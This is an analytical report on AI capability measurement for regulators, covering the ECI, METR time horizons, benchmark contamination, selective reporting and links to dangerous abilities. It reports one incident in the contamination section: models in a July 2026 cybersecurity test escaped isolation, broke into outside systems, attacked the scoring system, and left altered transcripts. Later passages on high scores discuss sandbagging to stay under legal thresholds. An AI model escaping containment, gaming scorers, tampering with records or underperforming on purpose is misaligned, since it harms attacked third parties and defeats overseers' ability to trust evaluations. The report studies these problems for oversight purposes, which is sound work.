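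Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, whereas METR's curve assumes that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their corrected curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

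### Turning ECI points into hours

Ho and colleagues checked their capability estimates against METR's time horizons, using the models that METR had also measured. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of these models and tested it on the rest. Google DeepMind funded the research and two of its researchers helped write the paper, though Epoch alone controls the index.

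The fit had an R-squared of 0.85, meaning capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data for a comparison. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and high correlations are easy to get with so few.

Their conversion formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

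on the paper's own scale, where GPT-5 at high effort scores 2.65. That gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. According to the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, which is between four and five ECI points. Epoch gives a similar rule of thumb on its page about the index: at the ECI's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling.

An R-squared of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rose steadily as developers released better models, and almost any two measures of AI progress over the same years would correlate. The comparison with single benchmarks is more informative, because scores on those benchmarks also rose over the period, yet most fit less closely.

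People have since used the ECI to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their models' performance on internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into horizons, and part from the difference between METR's self-contained tasks and the messier work inside a company, but the ratios do not separate the two. The gap is still a strong reason not to read an ECI score as the number of hours a model can save an employer.

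### Is one number enough?

Ho and colleagues concede that their method assumes a single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They chose this assumption for simplicity, to see whether the most basic version of the method would give useful results.

If the assumption holds, two models with the same ECI should get about the same score on any given benchmark. In Epoch's early fit, six models have ECIs within 0.3 points of each other, but their scores on a set of practice problems for the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are far apart.

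| Model | ECI | Practice AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 136.2 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 136.2 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended thinking | 136.3 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 136.4 | 51% |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 38% |

Chance probably accounts for some of the spread, but the two Claude models are at the bottom, and other data suggest that this is part of a pattern. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with the scores predicted from their capability estimates. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and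 Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text with images.

Epoch later named the pattern "Claudiness". It used principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a set of scores varies, to describe benchmark results as general capability plus this second dimension.

AI models from different developers differ much less from each other than they do from people. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. A single ranking of people and these models cannot fit both results.

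In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch dealt with this by giving every test-taker four scores instead of one. They added nine groups of people to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and the question-answering that older benchmarks test. The best models scored higher than every human group in science. In abstract puzzle-solving, they probably scored higher than average adults but lower than experts.

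The four-score version predicted held-out results considerably better than a single score did, which is good evidence that AI benchmarks measure more than one ability. The evidence for these particular four abilities is weaker. The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, so their calculations at first gave a different answer each time. They had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

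Epoch now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. A model might have a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, meaning that it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get a low general score despite being very capable in their own field. This is a serious weakness of the general score for anyone worried about a particular skill, such as hacking.

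A single score is useful because it still predicts much of the variation in benchmark results. Ho and colleagues' one-number model had an average R-squared of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at the others, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The method could have failed badly if mathematics, coding and general knowledge had improved independently.

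But the models behind those figures range in capability from below GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the paper, and any sensible index can tell such different models apart. Close rivals have nearly the same general capability, so their scores differ mostly because of specialisation and noise, as in the table of six models. The ECI can reliably separate a model from one released two years earlier, but it is much less reliable for deciding which of this month's three best models is ahead. Legal thresholds aimed at the frontier would often have to make that kind of distinction.

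### What a point is worth

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It adds that a score means nothing in isolation, and that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

Ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI (150 against 130), but 46% higher on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper (2.65 against 1.81). Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

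Critics of the ECI doubt that its points have a fixed size, as degrees Celsius do. The size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. On every benchmark, that curve equates the gain in capability from a score of 50% to 73% with the gain from 73% to 88%. No experiment has established that these gains are equal. A somewhat different curve could fit the scores about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Swapping one common curve for another would probably change only details, but if each benchmark could have its own curve, the data would determine little more than the order of the models.

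METR's time horizons began to lengthen faster in 2024, around the time the best ECI scores began to rise faster. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Changes in the tests could also explain part of the speed-up in both measures. From 2024 onwards, benchmark designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Those newer tests have slopes about one and a half times as steep as the older ones. METR's tasks also change as they get longer, from single small actions to whole projects. If these similar changes contributed to both speed-ups, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems. This explanation fits the data but is far from proved.

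The two measures also make the same progress look different on a chart. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a steady gain of 15 points a year is a straight line on an ECI chart, while the time horizon in hours grows eightfold each year. Readers may expect gradual change if they see only the ECI chart, or explosive growth if they see only the time-horizon chart.

Treating hours as the amount of capability leads to odd results, even though they look like the more natural unit. METR once estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the gain of 426 from that one update was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, and few people who used both models would agree with that. The estimates are still useful for describing the length of software task that each model completes half the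 time.

A legal threshold can avoid part of this dispute if it depends only on the order of two models, which stays the same however anyone stretches the scale. A rule covering "models at least as capable as GPT-5" does this, though it would be hard to apply to a model whose credible interval includes GPT-5's score of 150. If a rule instead covered "models ten points above last year's best", the models it covered would depend on the size of a point, and therefore on the curve that Epoch chose.

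## Leaked test questions and selective testing

A capability score is informative only if the model worked out its answers during the test. Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data, can raise a score without a matching rise in ability. Selective testing, in which a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, can do the same. Developers currently profit from high scores, so researchers have mostly looked for inflated ones. A law that attached duties to high scores would give some developers a reason to seek low scores.

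### How answers reach a model

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and most benchmarks are also available on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways that test questions or similar ones get into training data. A web crawl may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. Developers may fine-tune a model on practice questions that resemble the test, and some add the test questions on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard. Excluding the original file is not enough because, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets.

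A copy of a test question need not share any of its wording. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, includes one that asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report finding a function that does the same job, with different names and a different description, in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They call such items semantic duplicates, meaning that anyone who learns to solve one can solve the other. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. These are minimum figures, because the researchers searched all the data from later training but only 1% of the pretraining data.

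Keeping a test private stops its questions from leaking, but a model can still have a head start. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe a private genetics test written from published case reports, which a model may have read. In another of their examples, a model must predict which gene causes a disease from the evidence available at the time, but its training data includes the later discovery. A model may also have practised so many problems of one type that it recognises the template. Models that do well on new arithmetic word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

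AI agents, which can use software and sometimes the internet, can also find answers during a test. A software repair benchmark may include the project's version history, which contains the human programmer's fix. An agent with web access may find the whole benchmark online with its answers. Testers can cut the internet connection, but in July 2026 models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. The company that ran the test first said that the models had reached the answers, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues write that, in both accounts, the models had also worked out answers by another improper route during the same runs.

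### Why leaks are hard to detect

The oldest method of finding leaked test questions is to search the training data for text from the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues applied these filters and several others to semantic duplicates they had already found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of those from MBPP.

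Filtering can miss exact copies too. Olmo's developers filtered their data, but one of its training sets still contained at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which they reported results. They have since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the data was public, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose developers publish nothing.

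Outsiders can check a closed model for contamination only through its behaviour. They can test whether it assigns suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of a test question, or whether it does worse on reworded or newly written questions. Neither check can prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can hide the signs of memorisation, and a dishonest developer could also train on reworded versions. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone publishing a score should be able to enter "unknown" for contamination, which they write is often the truthful answer for closed models.

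### How much a leak raises a score

The best-known re-test was of GSM8k, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems that was then a standard measure of mathematical reasoning. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. To check that the new set was no harder, they gave both sets to 14 people, who solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.

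Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, and Phi and Mistral models did worse on them at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests memorisation, although this explained only about a third of the variation. The strongest models of the time lost almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think the more likely reason is that strong models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Their developers may also have been more careful about training data, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

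If that is right, the result is less reassuring for today's hardest tests. A leaked answer helps only on questions a model would otherwise get wrong, and the strongest models of 2024 rarely failed at grade-school arithmetic. Leaks could raise scores much more on a benchmark where the best models score 30%.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of a leak with tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each of the 2,048 tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact. Singh trained two add-ons for each model, each containing the facts for half of the tasks, to compare accuracy on the same task with and without exposure. Accuracy was about 25% without exposure, the same as guessing, and rose by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points with it, depending on the model and the type of task. The gains were almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks. The design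 shows convincingly that exposure caused the gains, but their size is a poor guide to the effect of leaks on commercial models, because the training repeated each record 32 times and Singh chose how strongly to apply the add-ons.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on leaked questions also raises scores on questions that have not leaked. They wrote four near-copies of each question in half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and mixed them into 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than versions trained on clean data. Scores on a related test barely changed for one of the models, Olmo, and rose modestly for another, so most of the gain seems to have been specific to MuSR.

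The researchers' claim that this rate of copying is realistic is debatable. They estimated it from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many natural duplicates, but found no duplicates of MuSR questions in Olmo's data. Near-copies of this one test also made up 5% of the training examples, and the models trained on them up to ten times. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The experiment is good evidence that near-copies can raise scores on unseen questions, but 10 points may be well above the usual effect.

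### Whether leaks change rankings

If every model has seen the same questions, all their scores may rise together without changing the ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this by ranking 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

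A result like this could mean that the method cannot detect leaks, so Xiao and Cheng also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It flagged 62% to 86% of those trained on the original wording and none of those trained only on legitimate practice material. On GSM8k, one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng switched to the reworded questions. Among the public models, only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a leak that helped the model more than its rivals. The largest advantage was about 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8k.

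However, the method failed to flag any of the models trained on reworded questions, and it would have missed most of the gains in Singh's experiment, because they survived rewording. Xiao and Cheng partly addressed this with a third set of newly written questions, which gave a correlation of 0.972 overall but only 0.862 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. Even new questions may not give a clean comparison if training on near-copies also raises scores on questions that never leaked, as it did on MuSR. The models are also old (they include Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5), and they differ so much in ability that most small distortions could not change their ranking.

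This evidence is still the best available on rankings, and it suggests that leaked test questions seldom put a weak model above a much stronger one. It is less reassuring about the top of a leaderboard, where a gain of three places can move a model from fourth to first.

Leaks that raise every model's score equally can still change which models a law covers, if the law uses a fixed score as its threshold. If every model gained five points, a rule covering "any model scoring 60 or more" would also cover models that would have scored 55 without the leaks, while a rule covering "the three highest-scoring models" would cover the same models as before.

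Leaks probably affect the easiest questions most. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions are less likely to leak because specialists write them in controlled settings and share them less widely, so the hardest questions provide much of the information a regulator can still get from an old benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues' data fit this argument, since easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in Olmo's training data.

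### How a leak passes into an index

If an index is a weighted average, a gain of ten percentage points on a test with a 10% weight raises the index by one point. A leak that gave GPT-5.5 such a gain would have erased Claude Opus 4.8's one-point lead on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026.

The ECI estimates capability using an S-shaped curve for each test, so the effect of an inflated score depends on the curves' slopes and the model's other results. Suppose a model scores about 50% on each of ten equally noisy tests, all with a slope of 0.15. At that level, one extra ECI point raises the expected score on each test by 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.75 percentage points. Ten extra percentage points on one test therefore correspond to a gain of 2.7 ECI points on that test alone. The other nine scores are unchanged, so the overall estimate rises by only about a tenth of this, or 0.27 points.

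For tests that share a slope, the general rule is approximately

rise in ECI = extra score / (slope × sum of p(1 − p) over all tests)

where p is the model's expected score on each test and all scores run from 0 to 1. The rule uses the noise formula from Epoch AI's *Methodology* and assumes that other models' results have already fixed the tests' difficulties and slopes. A test on which the model expects to score 95% adds only 0.0475 to the sum, against 0.25 for a test at 50%. As a model's older tests become saturated, a leak in one of the others therefore has more effect.

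| What happens | Plain average of ten tests | ECI-type estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 extra points on one test | +1 | +0.27 |
| The same, but six of the other tests are at 95% | +1 | +0.5 |
| 10 extra points on all ten tests | +10 | +2.7 |
| Independent random errors, typically 10 points per test | about ±3 | about ±0.8 |

The last two rows show why correlated leaks are the main problem. Random errors partly cancel out, because some raise a score and others lower it, and adding more tests reduces what remains. Leaks nearly always push scores up. If one careless web crawl picks up all ten tests, adding ten more from the same websites will not help. Epoch's credible intervals would not reveal the problem either, because its formula treats the errors in different scores as independent, so an interval could be narrow but too high.

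Such correlation is likely because a company that filters its data badly for one benchmark has probably done the same for others, and because a leak from one test can raise scores on another. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on near-copies of MBPP exercises, its accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, rose from 55% to 67%. Part of this gain may be real improvement at Python, which ought to count. But an index that included both tests would count the gain twice, as if the two scores were independent evidence.

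Unlike an average, a fitted index can largely correct for a benchmark that leaks to every model equally. The fit lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leaves the capability estimates roughly unchanged. But if only newer models have seen the test, they will look too capable relative to older ones, and progress will look faster than it was.

### Publishing only the best attempt

LMArena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, lets companies test unreleased models under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons and 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish every variant's results, so they could release the one that did best. The study's lead researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

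Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if the variants are identical, because some will score higher by chance. The researchers submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the gap between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it picks the best of several results. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would typically score about 20 points too high.

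The two sides disagree more sharply about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested large gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. LMArena's argument is stronger for the part of the advantage that comes from luck, because a model that enters with 3,000 lucky votes and then gets 3,000 ordinary ones loses half its advantage.

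Real differences between variants do not fade in this way. LMArena sees no problem with that, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the winning variant is the one LMArena's visitors prefer, and it may not be the best in other respects.

Companies also benefit because they can train on the questions that visitors type in. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of its comparisons, not 8.8%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

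To estimate how much data from the site helps, the researchers trained a model with and without it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mixture. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions similar to those on the site, and an AI model judges the answers. LMArena pointed out that doing well on ArenaHard is not the same as winning human votes. Rankings on the two usually agree closely, but they might not for a model trained on this kind of question.

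LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. It promised to state this policy more clearly. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by publishing every result and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time.

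When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, but correcting for style moved it only from second to fifth, so style as LMArena measures it does not explain most of the difference.

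LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied training on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

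Llama 4 Maverick ranked lower on other measures from the start. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page gives it an ECI of 132, which placed it 15th of 101 models at its release. A regulator who relied on the vote-based ranking would have assessed a model that the public could not download.

### Which effort setting counts

Developers now sell the same model with different effort settings, which control how much computation it uses before it answers. In Epoch's early fit, extended thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 4.4 points, more than the 2.7 points that ten leaked tests add in the example above. The two scores fall on either side of 140, so a law that applied to models with an ECI of 140 or more would cover the model only when it was scored with extended thinking.

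Effort settings are one part of elicitation, the choice of prompts, tools and computing effort used to draw out a model's ability in a test. Testers make some of these choices themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lets reasoning models write answers as long as their developers allow, but limits other models to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). It gives agents up to 500 steps for an AA-Briefcase task and 50 for an AutomationBench-AA task. Marking rules can matter just as much. When Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A" in April 2025, the score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, rose from 36 to 43.

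Readers often cannot tell what a score includes. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents that report AI test results, and only 13% gave the computing effort or similar limits. The percentage is rough because the coders often disagreed about when a question applied to a document, but it is low enough to suggest that most reports omit this information.

If a law is about danger, it makes more sense to use a model's score at the highest setting on sale than its score at the default setting, because someone planning a cyberattack would choose the highest. Most people use the default, but if a rule counted only that score, a developer near the threshold could lower the default and sell the stronger setting as an option.

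Even a test at the highest setting does not show the most a model can do, because a user can run the model many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Repeated attempts help a lot in hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether one has worked. A workable rule would therefore also need to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the spending per task that a test allows. These limits would have to rise as computation gets cheaper, or the tests would gradually understate what users can do.

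### When a high score becomes costly

Developers with high scores currently win customers and investors. If scoring above a legal threshold also led to audits, reports and possible delays, a developer just above it might prefer a slightly lower score.

Lowering a score is much easier than raising it. A model that answers hard questions correctly on a test whose questions have not leaked must have the ability, while a wrong answer may come from a lack of ability, a poor prompt, a low effort setting or deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. A law that imposes duties on high scorers has to treat a low score as evidence that a model is less capable, even though a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Experts advising the EU have therefore included safeguards against underperformance in their proposals.

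A developer might avoid getting a score without interfering with the model, by skipping a test or submitting too few results for an index to include the model. A law based on the ECI would therefore need a rule for models without a score.

Developers today deny that their models have seen the test questions. Under a legal threshold based on test scores, a developer could instead argue that its model's high score came from leaked questions and that the model's real ability is below the threshold. The regulator would find this hard to disprove because the developer holds the training data. One remedy would be to presume that the published score is correct unless the developer opens its training data to inspectors.

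Commercial pressure would limit how far companies understate their models' capabilities to regulators. A company cannot easily advertise a model as the best in the world while telling a regulator that it is mediocre, and customers would notice if the product were weaker. This protection is weakest for models used only internally, because the company does not sell them to customers.

### Defences and what they cost

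Private tests are the most obvious defence against leaks, but good ones take a lot of work to write. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems for GSM1k and discarded 43% of them, mostly because a second person got a different answer. To test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the developers' own servers, so they kept some problems in reserve in case the rest leaked. A regulator would face the same difficulty, because the regulated company would have received every question after the first official test.

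Some benchmarks regularly publish fresh questions, so that the latest are newer than a model's training data. Writing them is an ongoing expense, and new questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. A publisher can keep some old questions to link one edition to the next, but these are the most likely to have leaked. Fresh questions also do little to prevent inflated scores when a model has been trained on questions built from the same template.

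Some checks cost much less. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one, since a gain on only one is suspicious. Xiao and Cheng recommend publishing a second ranking based on reworded questions. Either check would expose careless contamination, but neither would stop a developer who knew about the check and trained the model to pass it.

Independent testers can run every model under the same conditions and without internet access, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase. They can also read the record of each run to see whether the agent looked up its answer or worked it out. They have to check every run because a benchmark's publisher cannot predict what a particular agent will be able to look up. The records may also be unreliable. Investigators of the July 2026 escape found altered transcripts, so testers of the most capable models need monitoring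 that the model cannot access.

To guard against misleadingly low scores as well as misleadingly high ones, independent testers would need access to every effort setting, to unreleased models and to people who know how to elicit the models' best performance. Developers have most of that expertise. A regulator could require them to help, but a developer that hopes to stay under the threshold has little reason to help testers get the highest score.

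## Whether a general capability score tracks danger

A regulator who uses a capability score to find dangerous models assumes that high scores mean a model is generally capable, that generally capable models have dangerous abilities such as hacking, and that models with those abilities put people at risk. General scores predict much of what language models know about dangerous subjects, but they are a poor guide to how a model behaves or who can misuse it, and they can miss specialised models.

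### From test scores to ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as how strongly a benchmark score supports a claim about an ability. For instance, a high score on GSM8k shows that a model can solve grade-school arithmetic problems. It is weaker evidence that the model is good at mathematical reasoning in general, which is the claim people usually want to make.

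To find out how carefully benchmark designers deal with this problem, the researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

About 78% of the 445 papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. 53% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% chose some of their questions because they were easy to obtain, which can make a test unrepresentative. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to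 work with, and a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

These figures describe what designers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has shown that it is. The experts also had to make many judgment calls. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Whether different tests agree also matters for a composite index. If many imperfect tests rank models in a similar order, they probably measure something in common. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations for all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks.

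Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of "reasoning" agreed with tests of "knowledge" about as well as with other reasoning tests, so combining the two in one index loses little information. Safety tests were much less consistent. Benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently from other benchmarks with the same label.

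Scores on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question says that a man and a woman both go to the gym and asks which is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

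Tests marked by an AI judge resembled each other more than tests of the same concept did, so a general score may partly measure skill at a certain style of test. Even so, capability tests agree strongly enough that a large gap in a composite index very probably reflects a real difference in ability.

### From general ability to dangerous abilities

The best-known evidence on this link is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything other than general capability. It combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared that score with the models' results on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The paper counts knowing less as safer, so its correlations are negative. Reversing the sign shows how closely hazardous knowledge rose with general capability and with training compute.

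| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For comparison, the researchers cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. Among these models, a regulator could therefore have predicted hazardous knowledge from general capability about as well as one can predict a student's ACT math score from their SAT math score. Compute predicted hazardous knowledge just as well, so there is no reason in these data to prefer a capability score. That may have changed, because newer training methods have weakened the link between compute and capability.

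The correlations are high partly because the models were so different. They ranged from a tiny Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. The correlations are probably weaker among models released within a few months of each other.

Knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question is also very different from being able to carry out an attack. Newer tests measure something closer to practical skill, and those in cybersecurity show that a general score may contain little information about a particular danger. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* page, so Epoch adds 34 and fits a separate Cyber ECI.

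Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used this kind of score to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered dangerous enough to justify a programme of more than $100 million to secure important software. The assessment put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

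The gap between the two models became visible only after researchers published harder tests. Some people had thought the models were about equal, based on tests where both scored near the maximum or on results from an early version of Mythos Preview. A regulator who relied on the older tests would have underestimated the stronger model.

Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in exploiting known software weaknesses. It is less certain that the model was also much better at finding new ones. At 21 organisations, serious weaknesses on record in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. The model found one minor weakness in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. Even a dedicated cyber score can therefore combine skills that have advanced at different speeds.

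Epoch's estimate compares Mythos Preview's cyber score with those of earlier models. It does not compare the model's cyber and general abilities, so it cannot show that a general score would have missed the jump. However, a law based on the general index could not have classified the early version, which had a Cyber ECI but no general ECI because too few general test results were available.

In biology, the research group SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the ECI's method. SecureBio reports that leading models have overtaken its human-expert baselines and are still improving. General scores rose over the same years, which fits the regulator's reasoning. But even when both scores rise together for years, one model can have a higher general score and a lower biology score than another released the same month.

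Developers sometimes rely on general capability in their own judgments of biological risk. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model's chemical and biological results with those of three open models "with similar capabilities". The coding model performed at or below their level. This is reassuring only if the three models are a suitable baseline, and "similar" was a loose description. Two of them, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, were seven ECI points apart in a table that Epoch AI published around the end of 2025.

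Autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without help, has the closest known link to general scores, as shown by the match between Ho and colleagues' capability estimates and METR's time horizons. But those horizons mainly measure software work, and a model that can finish a long programming job may still be unable to evade human control. Models with equal general scores can also differ in how well they act on their own. The "Claudiness" pattern in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant, but agentic skills are among those that matter most for hacking.

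General capability scores do not track the danger of narrow biological models. A hypothetical model called Rowan, trained only on DNA and protein sequences, could not process exam questions, so it would fail nearly every benchmark in a general index or, more likely, have no score at all. It might still help a trained biologist design something dangerous. Rowan is an extreme case of the specialised models that Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns about.

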